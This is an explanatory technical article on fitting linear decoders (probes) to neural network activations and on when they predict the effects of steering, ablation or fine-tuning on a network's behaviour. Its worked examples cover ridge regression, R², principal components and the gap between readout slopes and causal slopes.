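# Predicting changes in a neural network's function from its internal features with linear decoders

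## Features, functions and linear decoders

A linear decoder is a simple formula, fitted to data, that estimates a quantity from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers first used such decoders to find out what information a network holds at each stage of its computation. A more ambitious use is to predict, before altering a network, how shifting its internal numbers in some direction or training it further will change its behaviour. If a decoder estimates the behaviour well from the internal numbers, the shift in those numbers might be enough to predict the shift in behaviour.

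A neural network is a function. It takes an input x, such as a sentence or an image, and returns an output, and it gets from one to the other through a chain of layers:

x → h₁ → h₂ → … → h_L → output

Each h is a vector (a list of numbers) containing the hidden activations of that layer. In the language model Llama-2-7B, this vector has 4,096 entries for every token (a word or piece of a word). Llama-2-7B is a transformer, a type of network in which each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations at any layer as the encoded input plus everything the layers so far have added. A vector added at layer 10 therefore remains part of the activations at layer 20, along with its effects on what the layers in between add.

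The output features are the activations of the final layer, or the logits, which are the scores (one for each possible next token or class) that the network turns into probabilities. The network's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of how it computes them. Nobody can write out that mapping for every possible input, so researchers summarise it in a short list of numbers, called its function coordinates. For example, one coordinate could be the share of a fixed set of prompts that a chatbot refuses to answer.

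Barez and colleagues use "feature" only for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. In statistics, a feature is any number used to predict another, and a linear decoder requires only features in this broader sense.

### The decoder and how to fit it

A linear decoder has the form

y = Wh + b

where h is the vector of features, W a table of weights, b a constant and y the reading. Each reading is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, decoded the birth year of named people from the activations of Llama-2-7B at layer 8, on the last token of the name. Their decoder had 4,096 weights and one constant. Much of the literature calls the same object a linear probe. If the quantity is a category and not a number, a further step converts the readings into probabilities.

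A more flexible decoder would often be more accurate, but its results would be harder to learn from. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that a sufficiently flexible decoder can memorise random labels, in which case its success is weak evidence about the network. Many neuroscientists also keep to linear decoders because a linear readout roughly models what the next stage of processing could extract. The model is only rough because most of the steps between layers of a language network are not linear.

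To fit a decoder, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations hᵢ for each, and pairs them with the true values tᵢ of the quantity. Ordinary least squares picks the W and b whose readings miss the true values by as little as possible, counting each miss by its square:

minimise Σᵢ ‖Whᵢ + b − tᵢ‖²

This works badly when features move together. Suppose two activations are almost equal on every example, and the quantity is their common value. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 read it well. So do 1 and 0, and so do 101 and −100. The data hardly separate these options, and small random errors decide which one wins, an instability that scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, the manual page of a widely used Python library, gives as the motive for ridge regression. Ridge adds a charge for large weights:

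minimise Σᵢ ‖Whᵢ + b − tᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which leaves out the constant b. In the example, the penalty is 0.5λ for the even pair and 20,201λ for the wild pair, so ridge gives weights close to the even pair. Ridge shrinks weights most along directions in which the activations vary little, which can reduce the decoder's sensitivity to directions that the network never uses.

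Hoerl and Kennard (1970), who set out the method in *Ridge Regression*, already had prediction under intervention in mind, since they were concerned with fitted equations that people would use to control and optimise a process. They wrote that one can treat an unstable least-squares fit as a black box, but must then caution its users "not to take partial derivatives", a caution they thought useless in practice. A partial derivative describes how the output changes when one feature moves and the others stay fixed. Both pairs of weights for the twin activations read the original data about equally well, but raising the first activation alone by one unit moves the reading by 0.5 under one pair and by 101 under the other.

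### Held-out tests and R²

With 4,096 activations and only 4,000 examples, least squares can generally fit a decoder that matches every value exactly, even if the values are random. Researchers therefore score a decoder on held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to fit it. The penalty λ should also be chosen using examples left out of the fit. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation to choose among ten values of λ, ranging from a millionth to a thousand. This method splits the fitting data into five parts, fits the decoder on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats until each part has been used once for scoring. The final decoder is fitted on all five parts and scored once on separate test data.

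A decoder's score on held-out data measures how well it generalizes to whatever was new in the test. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) discuss a decoder that uses brain activity to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. They expect it to succeed on new recordings of the same two pictures even if it uses signals from the retina, which does not represent the category "cat". Testing whether the decoder has found category information requires pictures of different cats and dogs. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires the decoder to work on activations from an altered network, which cannot be tested by giving new inputs to the unaltered one.

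The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the readings account for:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (tᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)²

with t̄ the mean of the true values. Say four held-out examples have true values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the decoder reads 3, 4, 5 and 8. The squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the mean, 5, every time would give squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, or 20 in all. So R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

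A perfect decoder scores 1 and one that always guesses the mean scores 0, but a worse decoder can score below 0. If the decoder had predicted 8, 6, 4 and 2, the squared errors would sum to 80 and R² would be −3. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) reports strongly negative scores for some quantities when decoders without a penalty read the 768-number internal state of a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. Those scores led to a search for a suitable λ. Some studies, including *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026), leave negative scores as they are instead of rounding them up to zero, which makes such failures visible.

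### Decoding, encoding and where the method came from

Decoding predicts a quantity from the features, while encoding predicts the features from the quantity. Ivanova and colleagues explain that a decoder shows whether a quantity can be predicted from the activations, regardless of what else makes them vary, and an encoder shows how much of the activations' variation the quantity explains.

A decoder and an encoder can give very different weights to the same feature. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a case with two measurements, one carrying a signal s and noise n, and the other carrying only the noise. In the simplest version, the first equals s + n and the second equals n. The best decoder of s subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The encoder's weights are 1 and 0, because the first measurement rises by 1 when s rises by 1 and the second does not change. The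 decoder's weight of −1 therefore does not mean that the second measurement carries s.

A decoder that recovers a picture from brain activity runs against the direction of the brain's processing, inferring a cause from its effect. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a decoder runs in the same direction as the processing when it predicts a behavioural response, though they call such applications rare. A decoder that predicts a network's output behaviour from its hidden activations also runs in this direction. That helps, but it does not mean the decoder's weights are causal effects.

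According to Ivanova and colleagues, the idea of training a model to read a system's internal states came from brain-imaging studies of 2003 to 2008, and several groups applied it to artificial networks in 2016. In one of the 2016 papers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of an image network. They called these classifiers probes, which became the common name. The probes measured the network without influencing its training. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the sixteenth block. Neuroscientists still use linear decoders. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can reuse published brain data, uses a linear decoder of task and behaviour variables as the common exercise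 for all eight of its source papers.

### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network, made to see how its behaviour changes. Steering adds a vector to the hidden activations while the network runs, changing h to h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. Ablation removes a component, for example by setting an activation to zero or subtracting the part of h that lies along a chosen direction. Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights by training it further on new data. Merging combines the weights of two or more trained networks into one set, for example by averaging them.

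Steering, patching and ablating activations leave the weights unchanged, so the later layers apply the same function to the altered activations as before. Fine-tuning and merging change the weights, so they can change that function as well as the activations.

### The inference and its four premises

Attempts to forecast behaviour from features rely on one inference. If a linear decoder W predicts a behaviour well from the features of the unaltered network, and an intervention changes those features from h to h′, then the behaviour will change by as much as the decoder's output does, W(h′ − h).

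One reason to predict changes in a network's function with linear decoders is that measuring them directly can require generating a lot of text. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, needed about 128,000 generated texts per model to measure how steering one behaviour affects the others on a list of 67. To forecast the direction of these side effects, they used linear probes and a map between layers that they fitted only to unsteered text.

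For the inference to hold, the function coordinates must first capture the behaviour of interest. Emneby and colleagues summarise Llama's answer about a birth year as an expected decade, the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the model's probabilities. A model that splits its probability evenly between the 1920s and the 1980s scores 5, the same as one that puts all its probability on the 1950s. Even a perfect prediction of this average could therefore miss a change from one state to the other.

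The decoder must also read something that the network uses, which accurate readings do not guarantee. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained image network, its random layers cut the probes' error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, although the network had not yet learned to use the information they read. A probe can also read information that a trained network does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe's reading but left the model's behaviour unchanged. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weak decodability, where a probe extracts a correlated signal from familiar data, from steerability, where editing the signal changes the model's actions as it should. Emneby and colleagues call the corresponding property intervention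 faithfulness, meaning that after a shift along the probe's direction, the output should match what the shifted value implies.

The relation between features and behaviour must also hold after the intervention. Suppose fine-tuning doubled every activation in one layer and halved the next layer's weights on them. A decoder with no constant term, fitted before fine-tuning, would then output twice the old value, although the network's outputs would not have changed. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies how a change in one layer can cancel a change in another in deep linear networks. The doubling example is artificial, but a held-out score from the original network cannot rule out milder versions of it.

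Finally, the change must be small enough for a linear rule to approximate. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) motivates its predictors with a first-order approximation, in which a small step α along a direction d changes a downstream quantity φ(h) by roughly α times its slope in that direction. For example, if φ(h) = h², the slope at h = 1 is 2. For a step of 0.1, the predicted change is 0.2 and the true change is 0.21. For a step of 2, the predicted change is 4 and the true change is 8.

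## Coordinates for a network's input-output behaviour

A network's function is far too large for a linear decoder to predict in full. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts, and a language model has an output for each. Researchers get function coordinates that a decoder can predict by running the network on a sample of inputs and recording some property of the outputs.

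Sampling works better than the size of the space suggests. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, estimated the squared distance between two networks f and g from their outputs on N inputs:

d²(f, g) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|²

For a small image classifier, a few hundred images were enough to get within a few percent. The error of an average depends on how many inputs are sampled and how much the values vary, and hardly at all on how many inputs exist. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no squared difference exceeds C, the chance that the average over t random prompts is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2tε²/C²). With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 27% for 100 prompts and about 1 in 80,000 for 600, which is how many the paper used to compare 305 language models.

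The guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the sample. For example, if the sample consists of everyday questions, two networks that give the same answers to those can still give different answers to legal questions.

### Choosing the coordinates

The most direct coordinates are the network's outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) ran 1,018 language models on the same 10,000 passages of text and recorded the logarithm of the probability each model gave each passage. This represents every model, whatever its architecture, as a list of 10,000 numbers. Once each model's average and then each passage's average across models are subtracted, the squared distance between two lists, divided by 10,000, is roughly twice the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Computing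 the list for a model with 7 billion weights took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

These coordinates can also measure the effect of an intervention. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text between a model and its fine-tuned version, compared with 2.2 between random pairs of models. Reducing the weights to 8-bit precision moved models by 0.44 bits per byte, and it moved eight Llama-2 models in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between their shifts. A change in the function therefore has both a size and a direction in these coordinates, which can serve as the target for a linear decoder.

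The results depend on the choice of test inputs. The 10,000 passages came from the Pile, a public text collection, and models trained on the Pile assigned them higher probabilities than their benchmark scores would suggest. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) calls the choice of queries a major decision and expects the search for good query sets to become an active research area.

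Most purposes also need fewer than ten thousand coordinates, since outputs on similar passages rise and fall together. Principal component analysis replaces the coordinates with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation among the networks as one number can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. For the 1,018 language models, 42 components held 90% of the variation. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, applied a variant of the method to 151,407 snapshots of image classifiers, taken during training under 2,296 set-ups. Each snapshot's predictions on 50,000 images have 450,000 dimensions, yet three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure of the distances between snapshots, and fifty preserved 98%. Benchmark scores compress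 even further. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores among 77 language models, and three accounted for about 97%.

Principal components depend on the collection of networks they are computed from, so adding new networks changes the coordinates of the old ones. Wu and colleagues avoid this by using weighted sums with random weights, drawn once and then kept fixed. With enough of these sums, the distances between networks in any finite collection are approximately preserved with high probability.

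When the answer to a prompt is a single word, the scores of a few tokens may be enough to describe the network's behaviour. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They kept the probabilities of the seven day names and grouped all other tokens into "other", which gives eight numbers per prompt. In these coordinates, the typical answers lie along a closed curve. Traits such as flattery or caution spread over a whole response, so researchers have a person or another model grade the text, as Ong and colleagues did for their 67 behaviours.

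Some probes instead target a known variable of the task. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) trained linear probes on a network that plays the board game Othello, to read whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the player's own piece or holds an enemy piece. The rules of the game determine the right answer without reference to the network, so the target meets a condition in Ivanova and colleagues' definition of a probe, that the target features be "defined independently from the system". But the state of the board is a fact about the input, so a probe could read it perfectly while the network plays a bad move. To turn such a variable into a function coordinate, one has to read it from the network's answer, as Emneby and colleagues did when they converted Llama's answers about birth years into an expected decade.

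### One data point per input, or one per network

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) write B(M, x) for a model M's behaviour on one input x and B(M) for its overall behaviour. In their example, a chatbot answers prompts that describe medical emergencies. B(M, x) is 1 if the chatbot advises calling for help on prompt x and 0 otherwise, and B(M) is the percentage of prompts on which it gives that advice. In their hypothetical figures, B(M) is 85% for the original model, 90% after fine-tuning on medical facts and 20% after a further change to the prompt.

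Per-input decoding predicts B(M, x) for a single network from its activations on x. Each input supplies a data point, so large samples are easy to collect. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used probes on the prompt's activations to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would refuse to answer or break the required format. The probes still worked on test data from other distributions, though less well where the outputs were long. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, with 200 more for validation, to predict the token a model would produce k places ahead. Accuracy fell as k grew, and at eight places it was indistinguishable from a baseline that used only token frequencies, in every layer of all three models.

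A good held-out score here supports a claim about new inputs to the same network, but none about a second network.

Per-network decoding predicts B(M) from features of the whole network, so each network or checkpoint is one data point. These features can come from the network's weights or its outputs. For decoding from weights, *Model Zoos* (2022) provides large populations of trained networks, and found that simple statistics of each layer's weights generally predicted a network's properties better than the raw weights did. In *Hyper-Representations* (2024), linear probes on the weights predicted accuracy with an R² above 0.9 when the test networks matched the ones used for fitting. For decoding from outputs, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* used ridge regression on its 10,000 coordinates to predict benchmark scores. Its predictions of the average score over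 six benchmarks correlated with the true averages at 0.976.

That experiment had 996 data points, which is a large number for this setting, but they were less independent than the count implies. Many public models are fine-tuned copies of the same few originals, so the fitting data may include a model nearly identical to a test model. The study gives this as a reason to interpret the result conservatively. The result supports a claim about new networks that resemble those in the collection.

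Confusing the two settings makes the sample look larger than it is. Ten networks run on 1,000 prompts each give 10,000 rows of data but only ten networks, and a random split of the rows would put every network in both the fitting and the test data. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) avoided this in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. They scored 485 models under four versions of each prompt: plain, repeated, with "Let's think step by step" added, and with both changes. They kept all four rows for each model on the same side of the split, using 388 models for fitting and 97 for testing.

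The decoder predicted models' scores well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 on four of five benchmarks and 0.59 on the fifth. It was worse at predicting how much a model's score changed when the prompt changed, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.73. A decoder can predict scores well by distinguishing strong models from weak ones, but this helps little in predicting how much one model's score will change.

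The two settings do connect through averaging. If B(M) is the average of B(M, x) over N prompts, a linear decoder fitted input by input gives an estimate of it, because the average of the readings equals the reading of the average features:

(1/N) Σᵢ (Wh(xᵢ) + b) = Wh̄ + b

One could therefore fit a decoder on thousands of prompts and use it to estimate the overall refusal rate of the same chatbot.

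### A change that the coordinates miss

Studies sometimes reduce a network's behaviour to two numbers. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) represented up to 50 variants of a chatbot as points in two dimensions, based on their answers to up to 174 questions about the statistician R. A. Fisher. This reduction can lose information, as a smaller, invented example shows.

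Three networks, A, B and C, answer four prompts. Two are requests for help with something risky (picking a lock, making a poison) and two are medical questions. The output for each prompt is the probability that the network refuses.

| Network | Lock | Poison | Dosage | Side effects | Average | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
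| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A after fine-tuning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average is the mean of all four outputs. The contrast is the mean output for the risky prompts minus the mean output for the medical prompts. Apart from scale and origin, these are the two principal components of the outputs of networks A, B and C. The average accounts for 75% of the variation and the contrast for the other 25%, so together they seem to capture all of it.

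Fine-tuning then changes A so that it refuses the lock question 90% of the time and the poison question 10% of the time. Neither coordinate changes, so a decoder that predicted both perfectly would forecast no change. Yet the squared distance between A's old and new outputs is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, the same as between A and B.

Two components always capture 100% of the variation among three networks, because three points always lie in a plane. That figure doesn't guarantee that they will capture a change to a network, since an altered network can leave the plane. The simplest safeguard is to keep the original outputs and check how much of the measured change falls outside the coordinates, which in this case is all of it. This check still cannot detect a change on a prompt outside the four measured.

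### When the fit is perfect by construction

Predicting behaviour from features near the output can be nearly circular. In essentially all modern language models, as Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, point out, the scores for the next token depend linearly on the final hidden vector. In symbols, z = Uh, where z contains the logits, h is the vector that enters the output layer and U is the network's own table of output weights. Suppose the function coordinates are linear in the logits too, so that y = Cz + d. Then

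y = CUh + d

which is a linear decoder with W = CU and b = d. Given enough data, least squares will recover its readings exactly, and R² will be 1. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is a coordinate of this kind, and so is any principal component of the logits. A network with random weights would earn the same perfect score, so the score is no evidence about what training put into the internal features.

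Taking logarithms of probabilities does not always make them linear in h. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term that is nonlinear in h. This term is the same for every token, so subtracting another token's log-probability, or the average log-probability over the vocabulary, cancels it.

The formula also holds for steering at an earlier layer, since this doesn't change U. The change in the coordinates is then exactly CU times the change in h. However, finding the change in h requires running the steered network up to its last layer, after which a single multiplication gives the logits. Using the formula this way therefore measures the effect of steering rather than predicting it in advance.

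A fit becomes informative when non-linear steps separate the features from the coordinates, as when the features come from an earlier layer or the coordinate is a grade for a whole response. Golowich and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of longer continuations also have an approximately linear, low-dimensional structure, which the output layer does not guarantee. This structure is absent at the start of training and appears early on, so a good linear fit here reflects something the network learned.

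### How linear the network is in its inputs

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, also reports an R² for a linear fit to a network's outputs, but the fit starts from the inputs and uses no internal features. If g is the linear function of the input x that best matches the network f, the linearity score is

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance. A score of 1 means that the network behaves like a linear formula, however many layers it has.

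One of Eshbaugh's networks learned the curve x·sin(x) between −4 and 4, with an R² of 0.98 against the data. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat, and λ was −0.01. The network's output is a weighted sum of the 64 activations in its last hidden layer, plus a constant, so a linear decoder on those activations would have an R² of 1, by the circular argument above. Neither λ nor the decoder's R² shows how well a decoder would do on the first hidden layer, which would have to be tested.

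Other networks are close to linear in their inputs. One that predicted medical insurance costs had a λ of 0.92. λ also depends on which inputs one averages over. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The network's λ was about 0.65 in those districts and 0.29 in the poorest tenth.

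## From a decoded value to a predicted change

To predict a change, one applies the decoder to the features before and after the intervention and subtracts. If the intervention moves the features from h to h + Δh, the two readings are

before: Wh + b

after: W(h + Δh) + b = Wh + WΔh + b

and the predicted change is the difference, WΔh. Suppose a decoder of refusal rates gives two features the weights 0.3 and −0.1, and an intervention raises the first feature by 2 and the second by 1. The predicted change is then 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5.

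The constant b cancels, so a decoder whose output is too high by the same amount on every input still predicts changes correctly. The starting point h also cancels, so the prediction depends only on the shift. Steering adds the same vector αv on every prompt, so the predicted change is αWv for all of them and doubles when the strength α doubles. Ablation removes however much of the feature is present, so the shift differs between prompts, and the average predicted change is W times the average shift.

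### The readout slope and the causal slope

The network has its own rule for small shifts. Let f be the function that the remaining layers compute, from the features h to the behaviour y. Calculus gives

f(h + Δh) ≈ f(h) + J(h)Δh

where J(h), the Jacobian, is the table of partial derivatives of f at h. When y is a single number, the table has one row, called the gradient, and a computer can find it with one backward pass through the network, the calculation that training also uses. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, note that the approximation becomes exact as the shift shrinks to zero, but that the range in which it is useful is narrower where f curves more.

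For a small shift Δh in the features, the decoder predicts a change of WΔh, while the network's behaviour changes by about J(h)Δh. Each entry of W is a readout slope, which gives the change in the decoder's reading per unit increase in one feature. Each entry of J(h) is a causal slope, which gives the change in behaviour per unit increase when an intervention raises only that feature in the layer. Least squares fits the readout slopes to ordinary inputs, across which many features change at once. The decoder uses the same readout slopes for every input, whereas the causal slopes usually differ between inputs.

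### Two units that always move together

Suppose a hidden layer has two units that are equal on every input, and the network computes y = 2h₁, without using h₂. As with the twin activations described earlier, many decoders predict y perfectly, here any whose weights add up to 2. Ridge regression with a very small penalty gives almost exactly the one with the smallest weights, h₁ + h₂. This decoder has an R² of 1, even on held-out inputs.

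| Intervention | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both units by 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise only h₁ by 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Raise only h₂ by 1 | 1 | 0 |

The readout slopes are 1 and 1, and the causal slopes are 2 and 0. The decoder predicts the change correctly when the intervention moves the units together, as ordinary inputs do. It fails when the intervention raises one unit alone, which creates a state that no ordinary input produces.

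Neither more data of the same kind nor a more flexible decoder would help, because networks that compute 2h₁, 2h₂ or 5h₁ − 3h₂ would all give the same outputs on every ordinary input. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Ordinary inputs vary the features only in certain directions. If the average shift has any component outside those directions, the recorded features and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In the paper's experiments, more than 99.9% of a typical steering vector's length lay outside the directions in which the prompts differed. Each comparison used at most eleven prompts, which can differ in at most ten directions out of thousands, so larger samples would cover more. Determining the effect requires computing the gradient or running the altered network.

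One can also choose a shift that the data cover. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) distinguishes a probe's weights w from its activation pattern, Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The pattern describes how the features change, on average, when the probe's output rises. In the example, every perfect decoder has a pattern proportional to (1, 1), whatever its weights, and the forecast for a shift in that direction is always right. The forecast for a shift along the weights can be far off. A decoder with weights 101 and −99 also decodes y perfectly, but for a shift of (101, −99) it predicts a change of 20,002, while the measured change would be 202.

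For a common kind of probe that separates two classes, the pattern is the difference between the classes' average activations, which is also a popular steering vector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tried another remedy, restricting probes to the directions with the largest effect on later computation. The restricted probes steered much better than ordinary ones, particularly in early and middle layers, and often about as well as the difference between class averages. They detected the concepts nearly as well as ordinary probes did.

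### When the slopes agree

If f is linear and no feature is redundant, least squares recovers the causal slopes given enough data. For a curved f, a result called Stein's lemma covers one important case. If the features jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and none of them is redundant, then

Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹ = E[J(h)]

The left side is the W that least squares would find with unlimited data, and the right side is the causal slope averaged over inputs. Yan and colleagues use the lemma to interpret the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading activations with an average Jacobian.

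The proof is short for one feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The Gaussian density p(h) has the slope p′(h) = −h·p(h). Integration by parts then gives

E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh = ∫ h f(h) p(h) dh = E[h f(h)]

provided that f does not grow too fast. Because h has mean 0 and variance 1, E[h f(h)] is exactly the slope that least squares fits.

Only the formula for p′(h) depends on h being Gaussian, but the result can fail badly when h isn't. For f(h) = h³, the causal slope is 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average causal slope and the fitted slope are both 3. Guo and colleagues give an example with the same mean and variance, in which h is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Since h³ = h at both points, the decoder y = h fits perfectly, with a slope of 1, but the causal slope is 3. The decoder therefore predicts only a third of the effect of a small shift,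 even though it has an R² of 1 and no redundant features.

Even for Gaussian features, the lemma shows only that the fitted slope equals the average causal slope. If f(h) = h² and h is Gaussian with mean 0, both are 0, so a decoder would predict that a small upward shift in h leaves f unchanged. That is correct on average, to first order, but the causal slope is 2 at h = 1 and −2 at h = −1. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. In four language models, they found that the amounts by which the average Jacobian stretches different directions looked unlike those for the individual Jacobians.

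The decoder must also include every feature that affects the output. Suppose that y = 2h₁ and that h₁ and h₂ are Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. A decoder that reads both features recovers the slopes 2 and 0, but one that reads only h₂ gets a slope of 1.8, although changing h₂ does not change y. In a transformer, the output can depend on the activations at every token of the prompt, so a decoder that reads only the last token may omit features that affect the output.

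### How Gaussian real activations are

Ostrow and colleagues reject using the lemma for transformers because transformers' hidden activations are "notoriously non-Gaussian". Some features have extreme values far more often than they would under a bell curve, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. Ridge regression would then heavily shrink the weights in all other directions, even if the network relies on them.

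The extreme values seem hard to prevent by changing a model's design. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that small language models given a separate, protected channel for their answers developed the same extreme values inside it.

Activations in some layers are much closer to Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes the hidden activations that enter a transformer's sublayers as roughly Gaussian, apart from a few outliers. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used models of proteins to test a formula that assumes Gaussian activations, though for a different purpose. The formula was accurate to within 1% in layers without heavy tails and 5–9% too high in layers with them. However, the lemma requires the features to be jointly Gaussian, not just individually Gaussian. For example, if h₁ is Gaussian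 with mean zero and a coin flip decides whether h₂ equals h₁ or −h₁, each feature is Gaussian but the pair is not jointly Gaussian.

Yan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the remaining gap, which equals the covariance between the output and a term that measures how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian at each point. In Qwen3-8B, both this gap and the error inherent in fitting a straight line to a curved function shrank from the early layers towards the output. Readout slopes should therefore be a better guide to average effects in late layers than in early ones.

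### Forecasting the effects of sparse-autoencoder latents

Guo and colleagues measured how far apart the two kinds of slope are in practice, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

Each dictionary entry is called a latent. The vector dⱼ is its direction, and the number zⱼ is its activation, which is zero on most inputs. Researchers often look for latents whose activations correlate with a behaviour, then steer or ablate those latents to change the behaviour. They are using the correlation as a guide to a causal effect.

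The study covered one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving an antonym and adding two numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations for the task. For each latent, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe to how far the last token's activation vector extends along dⱼ. The probe's coefficient, a readout slope, predicts the change in output per unit of steering. They compared it with the gradient attribution, the average causal slope along the same direction. All comparisons were among prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted to all of a task's prompts would mostly pick up differences between answers.

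To measure the real effect, they steered the network up and down along dⱼ by a small step ε, a quarter of a standard deviation, on prompts that had played no part in choosing the latents. The realised slope is

[f(h + εdⱼ) − f(h − εdⱼ)] / 2ε

This test covered the ten latents with the largest probe coefficients in each task, giving 380 combinations of latent and task across the four models. The gradient attribution was closer to the realised slope than the probe coefficient was in all 380, and the median ratio between attribution and realised slope ranged from 1.000 to 1.001 across the models. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large and had the opposite sign to the attribution in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

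The gradients' near-perfect score is unsurprising, because a gradient is by definition the slope for very small steps, and these steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent. The size of the probes' error is more informative. Among 756 combinations selected using a statistical importance score, the attribution was typically 3% to 5% of the coefficient, so the error was not just a result of picking latents with large coefficients. Sampling noise alone does not explain this gap between attribution and coefficient either, since it produced a smaller gap in all 20,000 simulations for each model.

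Guo and colleagues split the gap into parts that sum to it exactly. One part arises when Stein's lemma fails, as in the h³ example. Another comes from features that vary with the probe's reading in the data but that the intervention does not change, as in the twin-unit example. Among the latents with the largest coefficients, each part was typically 40% to 73% of the coefficient, so correcting only one would leave a large error.

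The attribution became less reliable as the steps grew. Guo and colleagues next steered the 756 combinations by as much as the latent's highest activation on the test prompts. The attribution still had the right sign in 95–98% of cases, compared with 65–83% for the coefficient, but the actual slope differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in 4–24% of cases. At five times the highest activation, the slope differed by that much in 65–74% of cases, and steering changed the model's top answer in 30–68% of trials. Even then, the attribution was closer to the actual slope than the coefficient was at least 95% of the time.

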